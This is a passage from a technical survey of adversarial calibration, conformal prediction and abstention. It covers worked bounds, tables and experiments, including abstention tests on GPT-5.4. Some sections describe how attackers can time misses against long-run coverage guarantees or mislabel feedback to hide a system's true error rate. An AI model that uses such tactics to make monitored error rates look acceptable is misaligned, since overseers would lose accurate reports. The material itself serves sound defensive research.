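| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 | 1.6% |

The two terms are equal when N is the cube root of T, and the total is then T^(2/3). An average error of 1/N therefore takes N³ rounds.

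Real forecasters do not know the adversary's strategy. Hart removes the assumption that they do by using the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In games where each side has finitely many strategies and may randomise among them, the theorem implies that if each adversary strategy has a reply that keeps the expected error below a given level, then a single randomised strategy keeps it below that level against every adversary. This inference is not valid in general, but it applies to the calibration game because the game is finite once the forecasts lie on a grid and the number of rounds is fixed. The proof shows that the strategy exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

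### How small the error can be

For more than two decades, the best upper bound was of order T^(2/3), and for most of that time the best lower bound was of order √T. The √T bound comes from fair coin tosses, where even a forecaster who knows that the coin is fair sees fluctuations of that size. Researchers have since improved both bounds.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) raised the lower bound on calibration error to order T^0.54389 in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. The bound holds even against an oblivious adversary, which never reacts to the forecaster. They also proved that some exponent below 2/3 is achievable, without giving a value. Dai and Fishelson gave an explicit exponent of 0.662942 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026).

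| Bound | Order of total error | Total for a million rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, from coin tosses | T^0.5 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1,834 | 0.18% |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.662942 | 9,498 | 0.95% |
| Upper, Hart | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1.00% |

These figures leave out constant factors, except in the last row, where Hart's proof gives 1% with the constant included. Nobody knows whether the best possible average error after a million rounds is closer to 0.2% or to 1%.

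Dagan and colleagues' upper bound relies on the minimax theorem, so it came without a usable algorithm. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* gave one in July 2026. Its running time is polynomial in T, which theorists count as efficient, but it grows as T^(7/2) times a logarithmic factor, so a million rounds would take something like 10^22 steps. The older methods, with error of order T^(2/3), are the realistic choice for anyone building a system today, and their error bound is only slightly worse.

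The number of rounds matters far more than the exponent. A malware scanner may see a million files in a short time, but US Patriot units fought only 11 engagements in the 2003 war. For 11 rounds, the best average error that Hart's calculation guarantees is about 43%, compared with 50% for always forecasting 50%.

Both of the newer exponents come from a board game that Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant introduced in 2021 and Dagan and colleagues extended. A "pointer" chooses an empty cell in a row. A "labeler" writes a plus or a minus there, and may also erase any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right. The pointer wants many signs left at the end, and the labeler wants few. The cells stand for forecasts from low to high, and a plus marks a forecast at which events have happened more often than stated. Suppose, as in Hart's proof, that the forecaster knows the current chance of the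 event, say 30%. If there is a plus at 60%, the forecaster can say 60% now, overstate the chance, and offset some of the earlier understatement. Saying 20% would understate the chance again, so a plus at 20% can't be reduced this way, and the labeler can erase only pluses to the right of 30%. The signs left at the end represent errors the forecaster never had the opportunity to cancel. A good strategy for the pointer translates into a strong adversary, and a good strategy for the labeler into a better forecaster.

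### Smooth calibration

Tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the ordinary calibration error. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts 50% in each of T rounds, when the event occurs in exactly half of them. This forecaster's calibration error is zero. If every forecast shifts by a different amount, too small for any user to notice, each forecast value occurs only once and differs from its outcome by about one half, so the total error rises to about T/2.

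Smooth calibration error avoids this by judging nearby forecasts together. With p for the forecast in a round and x for the outcome (1 or 0), it is

smooth calibration error = the largest possible value of Σ f(p)(x − p)

where the sum runs over all T rounds. The function f gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do. Imagine an inspector who chooses the weights to expose as much error as possible, but who must treat 29.99% and 30.01% almost alike.

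*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example in which it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The ordinary error, summed over the 300 days, is 100, which is very large. But it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, exactly 30%, so the smooth error is only about 0.02.

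A deterministic forecaster can keep the error low under this measure. Suppose the adversary again makes the event happen only when the forecast is below one half, and the forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99%. The event then happens every second round, a frequency close to both forecasts. Over a million rounds the ordinary error is about 500,000, as the impossibility proof requires, while the smooth error is about 50. This does not contradict Oakes's theorem, which concerns a measure that counts the two forecasts separately. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic procedure achieves low smooth error against every adversary, including one who sees each forecast before choosing. The forecaster therefore does not need to keep its forecasts secret or protect a random seed.

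*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple algorithm for forecasting against an adversary who chooses the outcomes. The distance to calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated, and the algorithm keeps it to at most 2√T+1 over T rounds. Smooth calibration error is never more than twice this distance.

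One algorithm tracks the record of a hypothetical forecaster that sees each outcome before choosing its forecast. On a grid with spacing 1/m, the algorithm finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low or exact on average and the higher too high or exact. The hypothetical forecaster chooses whichever is closer to the outcome. The new error offsets any past error at that grid point, so the cumulative gap between forecasts and outcomes at each point never exceeds 1, and the ordinary calibration error is at most m + 1. The real forecaster must predict before seeing the outcome, so it states either neighbour, which is at most 1/m from the hypothetical forecast. Its distance to calibration over T rounds is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, which is 2√T + 1 when m = √T. For a million rounds, the bound is 2,001, or about 0.002 per round.

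Smooth calibration does not protect an operator who acts on a sharp threshold. In the example with 50.01% and 49.99%, an operator who prepares for the event whenever the forecast exceeds 50% is wrong in every round, although the smooth error is tiny. Foster and Hart (2021) point out that the two actions have nearly equal expected losses close to the threshold, so the operator can randomise between them with little added loss. The operator would then be wrong half the time, which is no worse than always preparing or never preparing. Chow's rule would need the same randomisation near its threshold before an operator could rely on smoothly calibrated forecasts.

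### Why √T is the limit for smooth error

Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, showed that a forecaster facing fair coin tosses can keep the distance to calibration as low as order (log T)^(3/2), so coin tosses do not prove that the √T lower bound applies here too. When events have occurred more often than forecast, the forecaster can say 51% instead of 50% until the balance returns, and this small change adds little to the smooth measure. The best adversary they found forced an error of order T^(1/3).

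In November 2026 Ji and Gu closed the gap with an adversary that makes this correction expensive. (They developed the proof partly with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model.) The adversary tracks the running excess S, the number of events so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and draws the next event with probability

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3.

For a million rounds, r is about 333, so an excess of 100 raises the chance of the event to 57.5%. To reduce the excess, the forecaster must overstate that chance, for instance by forecasting 58.5%. It ends up overstating when its forecasts are above one half and understating when they are below, and under the weighting f(p) = 1/2 − p both errors add to the weighted sum. This round adds 0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085 on average. Against a fair coin, the same one-percentage-point overstatement would have added 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

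The forecaster could instead let the excess grow. Once it reaches r in either direction, the adversary repeats one outcome until the end, so that the event occurs in every remaining round if S is positive and in none if S is negative. The excess then cannot shrink. Either way, the error is of order √T, and Ji and Gu prove an expected error of at least (9/155)√T for every forecaster. An oblivious adversary can do equally well by simulating the game in advance against the forecaster's average predictions.

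This settles the growth rate but not the size. For a million rounds, the proven bounds are 58 and about 4,000, and the upper bound is twice the distance that the simple algorithm guarantees.

### When the adversary changes only a little

All these guarantees are for the worst case in every round. Many environments are less hostile, and a forecaster built for the worst case is less accurate in them than it could be. If the chance of the event never changed, a forecaster could simply announce the average of earlier outcomes and update it at longer and longer intervals, but an adversary could easily defeat that method.

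In May 2026, Liu and colleagues designed algorithms whose error depends on how much the environment changes, which they measure in two ways. C is the sum, over all T rounds, of the distance between the event's chance in that round and the median chance. W is the number of stretches within which the chance stays constant. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the ordinary calibration error is at most the smaller of √T + (TC)^(1/3) and √(WT). The forecaster does not need to know C or W beforehand, because the algorithms test as they run whether the outcomes still look stable.

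Some invented cases with a million rounds show why both measures are useful:

| Chance of the event | C | W | Bound from C | Bound from W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drifts steadily from 10.0% to 10.4% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Jumps once, halfway, from 10% to 90% | 400,000 | 2 | 8,368 | 1,414 |
| Alternates between 10% and 90% | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,368 | 1,000,000 |

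C stays small under slow drift, and W stays small when changes are abrupt but rare, such as a single new attack campaign. An opponent who keeps switching makes both large, and the guarantee falls back to roughly the old T^(2/3). The algorithms therefore help most in the quiet periods between attacks, and an opponent can remove that benefit by continually varying its behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also study a version of the error that squares each difference between stated probability and observed frequency. For this version, they use a grid that is finer near the typical chance of the event and coarser elsewhere, and the total falls to the smaller of (1 + C)^(1/3) and W, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

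### Passing the test while knowing nothing

A forecaster who can be calibrated against any adversary needs no knowledge of the world. Foster and Hart (2023), in the published version of *Calibeating*, remark that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters. Their 2021 paper reproduces the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, where events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time across 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart argue that calibration on yes-or-no events is easy enough that such a record should surprise nobody, though they do not suggest that the site hedged its forecasts to achieve this.

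Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider whether a better test could catch an ignorant forecaster. They start with a weak test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. The forecaster can say 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they have been neither. The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of events by more than 0.5. After 1,000 rounds, the average forecast is therefore within 0.0005 of the frequency, and the forecaster passes even though the forecasts are absurd.

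They then prove that better tests of the same general kind fail too. The result covers any test that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed. However much data the test uses, an expert who knows only the test can choose forecasts at random in a way that passes it with nearly the same probability as the informed forecaster.

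The result assumes that the tester rules out nothing about how the data arise. It also does not cover some tests that require the expert's whole theory at the start, including conditional predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct one that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass. A buyer who receives only a stream of forecasts can run only tests that an ignorant expert can pass. As a precaution, the buyer can obtain the program itself, including its random seed, and check what it would have predicted after histories that never happened, which at least makes the stronger tests possible.

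### What a user of calibrated forecasts can still rely on

The reply to this objection is that calibrated forecasts limit the harm to the person who acts on them, even if the forecaster is ignorant. They do this by limiting the person's regret, which is how much they could have reduced their losses by acting differently.

For the malware scanner from the first section, for example, the loss is 50 for missed malware, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a human review. At a probability p of malware, the expected loss is therefore 50p for calling a file harmless, 10(1 − p) for calling it malicious and 1 for sending it for review. Suppose the operator always takes the best action for the stated p, but the true frequency of malware among files given that p is different. For each file, the loss from choosing the wrong action is at most 60 times the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency,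 because 60 is the largest difference between the slopes of the three expected-loss lines. Summing over all files gives a regret of at most 60 times the calibration error.

Hart's proof guarantees an average error of 1% for a million rounds, so that comes to 0.6 per file, compared with 1 for reviewing every file. The guarantee is therefore meaningful but weak for this operator, who would need an average error nearer 0.1% to have a comfortable margin. Forecasts have to be more precisely calibrated when the losses are more unequal.

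Regret is also a modest standard. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a regret bound compares the user's results with those of one fixed action, or of a fixed rule for swapping one action for another. It does not compare them with what a better-informed forecaster would have made possible. If a calibrated but uninformative system gave every radar track the same probability of being a missile, its operators could match the better of two policies, firing at everything or firing at nothing. Arora and colleagues' objection to hindsight comparisons also applies, because the calculation holds the outcomes fixed even though a real opponent might have responded to different actions.

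Full calibration has the stronger property that, whatever the user's losses, the best rule for turning forecasts into actions is to take the forecasts at face value. This helps when one team makes the forecasts and others act on them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than an old, uncalibrated model suggested. When a more accurate, calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

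With many possible outcomes, full calibration becomes impractical because the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues show that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious user. It requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. For the scanner, this means checking three groups (files it passes, blocks or sends for review) instead of every stated probability. A user who knows only that this condition holds, and wants the best result in the worst case consistent with it, should again take the forecasts at face value. The condition depends on the user's losses, so if the loss from a false alarm doubles, some files move to a different group and someone has to check the averages again.

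## Adjusting uncertainty after each error when the data shift

Most operators take an already trained model and correct its probabilities once, using a batch of labelled examples, rather than build a forecaster designed to withstand an adversary. The correction works while new inputs resemble that batch. Since 2021, statisticians have developed methods that keep correcting after every error, and some of the methods' guarantees hold for any sequence of data.

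### Why a one-time correction fails

The best-known correction is temperature scaling, where T is the constant that divides each class's raw score z:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An uncorrected network uses T = 1. If the raw scores for three classes are 5, 2 and 1, it gives the first class a probability of 93.6%. Raising T to 2 lowers that probability to 73.6% but doesn't change the predicted class. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training.

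Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that adjusting a single number, the temperature T, corrected most of the problem. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured by grouping predictions into 15 bins by confidence, fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that later inputs would come from the same distribution as the examples used to choose T.

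Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In a third dataset, which recorded clicks on online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values. The table gives the average calibration error per prediction for the median and the upper quartile of the shifted datasets.

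| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advert clicks, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advert clicks, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the images but left large errors under strong distortion. On the advert data it made calibration worse.

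Both studies tested networks several generations old, and newer image models fail differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models were underconfident on familiar images. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, so up to a point it improved these models' calibration. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one model, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6% on familiar images. But correcting underconfidence means raising the stated probabilities, which worsens calibration once the images change enough. For another model, EVA, temperature scaling added 3.4 percentage points of calibration error at the highest level of distortion.

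Other new models are still overconfident under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures. On two of the datasets, the average calibration error of encoders trained on such pictures rose from 2.3% in clear conditions to 44% under moderately heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling did not offset this decline in calibration. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy averaged 15%, yet a rule for rejecting low-confidence predictions accepted nearly all the predictions.

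The evidence on language models is similar. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, but gaps remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that its main method cut average calibration error from 14% to 8% when the language of the questions changed. A variant that worked well on familiar data did worse than no correction when the mathematics questions came from a different dataset.

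### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, because all it needs is a score for how badly the model's prediction fitted each past outcome. The hit rate is the share of sets that contain the true answer. (Papers on conformal prediction call this "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the share of inputs that a system answers.)

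Suppose a security team forecasts how many malicious emails will arrive each day and uses the absolute error as its score. Its last 19 errors, sorted by size, were 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 95 emails. If tomorrow's error is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 16/20, or 80%, chance of being among the 16 smallest. The 16th smallest past error is 80, so a forecast of 300 emails becomes the set from 220 to 380, with a hit rate of 80%.

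For a malware scanner, the set is a list of labels. A set that contains both "malicious" and "harmless" amounts to abstaining.

The calculation holds for any model and any distribution of errors, provided the errors are exchangeable. If an attacker sends 500 more emails than forecast every day, each new error is larger than all 19 old ones, and the hit rate falls to zero.

### Adaptive conformal inference

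Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the scores but adjust the error level that determines which past score sets the margin. After each round,

next level = current level + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set failed to contain the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level gives a wider set. With a target of 20% and γ = 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 8 percentage points and each hit raises it by 2.

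The security team interpolates between its past errors to get a margin of 100 × (1 − level) emails. Suppose an attacker changes tactics on day 5 and, for simplicity, that the team keeps using the same 19 past errors.

| Day | Level | Margin | Forecast error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 | 35 | hit | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 78 | 60 | hit | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 76 | 10 | hit | 0.26 |
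| 4 | 0.26 | 74 | 50 | hit | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 72 | 93 | miss | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 80 | 88 | miss | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 88 | 95 | miss | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 96 | 90 | hit | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 94 | 86 | hit | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 92 | 91 | hit | 0.10 |

The adaptive margin missed three times, while a fixed margin of 80 would have missed on all six days from day 5. But the three misses came in a row at the start of the attack, just after four quiet days had narrowed the margin.

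The level also keeps a running account of the misses. After ten days it equals 0.20 + 0.1 × (10 × 0.20 − 3) = 0.10. It cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method outputs a set with every possible answer, which cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1, it outputs an empty set, which must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and this limits how far the number of misses can be from the target. If a₁ is the starting level, then over T rounds

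|share of misses − target| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of data, even if an adversary sees each set before choosing the outcome. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, much faster than calibration error can shrink against an adversary, because the method has to get only one average right instead of one for each stated probability.

The guarantee can still take many rounds to become useful. With the 10% target and γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. The security team's larger step lowers the bound to 0.9 points after 1,000 rounds, but it makes the team's margins vary much more from day to day.

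### Tests on markets and an election

Gibbs and Candès first predicted the daily volatility of share prices, using a standard financial model that they refitted each day to about five years of data. They examined 12 stocks and presented the four on which a fixed error level had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the fixed method did not cover the volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target on all 12 stocks.

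The second test repeated the core of a method The Washington Post used on election night in 2020 to predict each county's vote. Eastern counties report earlier than western ones, so Gibbs and Candès ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone. The hit rate dropped sharply with a fixed level when the time zone changed, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method.

These results are encouraging for ordinary drift, but neither test included anyone trying to defeat the predictions. The stock graphs also average the hit rate over 500 trading days, so a week with five misses lowers it by only about one percentage point. The hit rate fluctuated much more when Gibbs and Candès measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the forecast.

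### The worst week

The long-run guarantee applies to the average error rate over time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee, but the usual one is not available when the shift is large and unknown. For daily predictions, a 10% target allows about 36 misses a year, and a system could meet that target even if all of them fell on consecutive days during an attack.

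An attacker can exploit this because the bound limits the total number of misses, but the attacker can choose when they happen. With Gibbs and Candès's settings, 200 straight days without a miss raise the error level from 10% to 20%, which narrows the sets. An attacker who then strikes can cause about 22 misses in a row before the level returns to 10%.

A useless method can also satisfy the guarantee. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system can "cheat" by outputting every possible answer in most rounds and an empty set in the rest. For an 80% target, four full sets followed by an empty one give exactly the right hit rate. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a "Trivial Predictor" as a baseline to show that the hit rate alone reveals little.

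Adaptive conformal inference itself comes close to this if the step is large enough. If the security team set γ = 10, a hit would raise the level from 0.2 to 2.2 and make the next set empty. The resulting miss would lower the level to −5.8, and three full sets would follow before it returned to 0.2. Each block of five days would contain exactly one miss, whatever the attacker did, and only one of the five sets would be useful.

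Gibbs and Candès prove that, under a model of gradual change, the chance of a miss stays close to the target, on average, at each round. The model does not cover attacks that start suddenly.

### What stronger guarantees cost

Bastani and colleagues require a method to achieve the target hit rate separately for each margin it uses and for each group of inputs the operator names in advance. The trivial method fails this requirement because its full sets are right 100% of the time instead of 80%. Their algorithm meets it even against an adaptive adversary.

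Each combination of margin and group needs enough data, because after n occurrences its hit rate can still differ from the target by something like 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 100 rounds and 1 point for 10,000. The operator must also be able to recognise the group when the input arrives. For example, a security team can ask for the right hit rate on emails from new senders, but not on emails that arrive during an attack it has not yet noticed.

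Other researchers score the margin itself. With an 80% target, each email of unnecessary margin adds 0.2 to the loss and each email of shortfall adds 0.8. If the forecast error is always 50 and the largest possible margin is 100, the trivial method has an average loss of 16 a day, while a constant margin of 50 has none. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar calculation. Its "strongly adaptive" methods keep regret low over shorter periods, such as a week, as well as over the whole run. However, *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) argues that this kind of regret often has no direct connection to the hit rate, so low regret in a given week does not guarantee that 80% of that week's sets contain the truth.

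*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proves that, on arbitrary sequences, a method must miss more often than the target if its prediction sets are nearly as short as the best fixed interval chosen in hindsight.

Protection against shifts can make a system less accurate when the data are stable, because a constant step keeps moving the margin. Later versions use steps that shrink over time, so the margin can settle, but their long-run guarantee is weaker. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) worked out how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. They require the share of misses after T rounds to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. A constant step achieves β = 1, and β = 0 amounts to no requirement.

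The critical value is β = 1/2 because chance alone makes the number of misses vary by an amount on the order of √T. Over a million rounds, even an ideal forecaster who knows the distribution and has exactly a 10% chance of missing in each round will typically be about 300 misses above or below the expected 100,000. A tighter requirement forces a method to widen or narrow good sets just to balance the count. Gui and colleagues prove that the number of rounds on which any method's hits and misses differ from the ideal forecaster's must grow at least as fast as √T when β is at most 1/2, and as T^β when it is larger.

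Their own method achieves these rates. It uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the count of misses is about to break the requirement. For β = 1/2 and a million rounds, it differs from ordinary conformal prediction on roughly 1,000 rounds, compared with about 32,000 for adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps (leaving out constants). During an attack, however, this looser requirement also allows roughly 1,000 excess misses over the million rounds.

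### Learning when to refuse from partial feedback

All these methods require the true answer after each round, but when a system abstains, it often gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this situation called ExAUL.

A language model drafts an answer to each question, and the system gives the draft a confidence score, for example by measuring how well it agrees with five other sampled answers. The system then draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates and gives the answer if the score is at least that high. The user marks the answer right or wrong. If the score is below the threshold, the system refuses to answer and nobody marks the draft.

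A right answer has no loss. With a tolerated selective risk of 10% and 30,000 questions, the loss is 0.994 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for a refusal. Given these losses, Chow's rule is to answer when the chance of error is below about 10.6%.

A single mark gives information about many thresholds. Suppose the score is 0.75 and the system draws a threshold of 0.60. It answers, and any threshold up to 0.75 would have led to the same answer, so the mark reveals the loss for all of them. If it draws 0.90 instead, it refuses, and it learns the loss only for thresholds above 0.75, which would have refused too. The system then updates the weight of each threshold whose loss it knows:

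new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss / chance)

Here η is a learning rate, and "chance" is the probability of drawing a threshold that reveals this loss, plus a small constant. Dividing by "chance" makes up for losses that are seldom revealed. Thresholds with higher weights are more likely to be drawn next.

The guarantee holds even against an adaptive adversary, as long as the adversary cannot see the current draw. If the target is 10% and the system answers half the questions, then with 95% probability the selective risk is at most about 24% after 30,000 questions and 12.5% after a million. The bound sets no minimum coverage. A system that refused every question would satisfy it, because Lee and colleagues define selective risk as equal to the target in that case.

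A later revision of the paper tests the method with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The questions came first from TriviaQA and then from Natural Questions, a harder set. With a 10% target and 30,000 questions, ExAUL still controlled selective risk after the switch, but errors rose sharply in a version that learned only about the threshold it had drawn.

In longer tests with 60,000 questions, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 7.2% when Natural Questions made up the last fifth of the stream and 11.1% when it made up the last four fifths. Across these and similar streams, selective risk was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. An operator who saw only the overall rate would not have known that the error rate on the harder questions was well above the target.

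Lee and colleagues also had a language model play an adaptive adversary. It began with only hard questions, and the system responded by refusing more often. The adversary then mixed hard questions on which the answering model was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Selective risk stayed below the 20% target, but that target was lenient, and a determined human attacker might have found more effective questions.

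The method also depends on users marking answers honestly and accurately. In the question-answering tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, marked the answers instead. It disagreed with human annotators on 8.3% of about 4,300 answers, which is close to the 10% target error rate. The guarantee covers only the errors that users report, so a hostile user who marks wrong answers as right can raise the true error rate far above the target while the reported rate stays below it.

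## Declining inputs that an adversary has planted

The abstention method for language models at the end of the last section assigns the same loss to every refusal, whoever sent the question, so an adversary who floods the system with hard questions raises its losses whether it answers or refuses. Since 2020, computer scientists have also studied a scoring rule that counts every error but counts a refusal only if the input was ordinary, because refusing an input that an adversary planted is the right response. This is difficult because the system cannot identify the planted inputs, and there may be any number of them.

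### Judging a whole batch at once

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) begins with a system that receives its test inputs in a single batch. The system first trains a classifier on n labelled examples from an ordinary source. An adversary who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm then replaces any number of the n ordinary test inputs. The system examines the resulting unlabelled batch and decides which inputs to refuse.

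The system must see the whole batch before it chooses which inputs to decline. If it had to choose beforehand, the adversary could find one input that the system answers wrongly and submit it 10,000 times. In a batch, those copies form a cluster that the system can detect.

Suppose a scanner measures one feature of each file on a scale from 0 to 100, and the malicious files are those inside some unknown interval. If the malicious training files range from 45 to 55 and the harmless ones lie at or below 38 and at or above 65, the scanner can refuse to classify files between 38 and 45 and between 55 and 65, and make no errors. If the training files are all harmless, the malicious interval could lie in any gap between them. The scanner can then refuse the files in every gap that holds more than, say, 20 test files and classify the rest as harmless. The malicious interval fits inside a single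 gap, so the scanner makes at most 20 errors.

For more complicated rules, the guarantee depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. This flexibility is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules label a file malicious if it lies at or above some cut-off. They can label any single file either malicious or harmless, but no cut-off labels the lower of two files malicious and the higher one harmless, so their VC dimension is 1. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three files without also containing the middle one.

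Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches the candidate rules for one that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when no rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of the batch. This limits the errors because the true rule is a candidate, so the search would continue if the classifier were still wrong on more than that share. The algorithm never refuses a training example, so it seldom refuses fresh ordinary inputs, which come from the same source.

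With VC dimension d, the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs that the system would refuse are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals, 10,000 files and δ = 5%, the bound is 7.6%. For a million files it is 0.9%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the sum of the two shares cannot in general shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas the error of ordinary learning without an adversary shrinks roughly as d/n.

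The 7.6% is a share of the whole batch, not a selective risk. It allows up to 760 errors among 10,000 files. If the adversary planted 9,000 of them and the system refused 8,500, those errors could make up about half of its 1,500 answers.

### A price for each refusal

In 2021, Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, gave each refusal a fixed price instead, as in Chow's rule. For any choice of refusals, their method works out the largest loss that any rule consistent with the training labels could cause on the batch, and it picks the refusals that make this worst case as small as possible. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs α, the average loss is at most

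α × (share of inputs planted) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

For intervals, with 10,000 files, a penalty of 0.1 per abstention and 10% of files planted, the bound is 0.010 + 0.006 = 0.016 per file. The first term is the loss the system would have if it knew which files were planted and refused exactly those. The second term shrinks as d/n, so using a single combined loss avoids the square root that comes from limiting errors and false abstentions separately. The combined loss also penalizes refusing planted files. An adversary who plants the entire batch can push the bound slightly above 0.1 per file, which is the loss from having people review everything.

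Both methods rely on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule for a set of labelled data. Kalai and Kanade point out that this task is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible in the worst case, even for some very simple kinds of rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for an easier task, in which the system accepts or rejects the whole batch. The system must have low error on any batch it accepts, and it must usually accept a batch from the same source as the training data.

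Judging a whole batch is no easier in general than judging single inputs. Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any efficient method for judging whole batches that works for every training distribution can be converted into an efficient method for judging single inputs. Judging single inputs was already known to be intractable even for rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary, so judging whole batches is too. Efficient methods therefore need assumptions about the training data. Rejecting whole batches also lets an adversary who gets a batch rejected block all the ordinary inputs in it.

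### A stream with planted inputs

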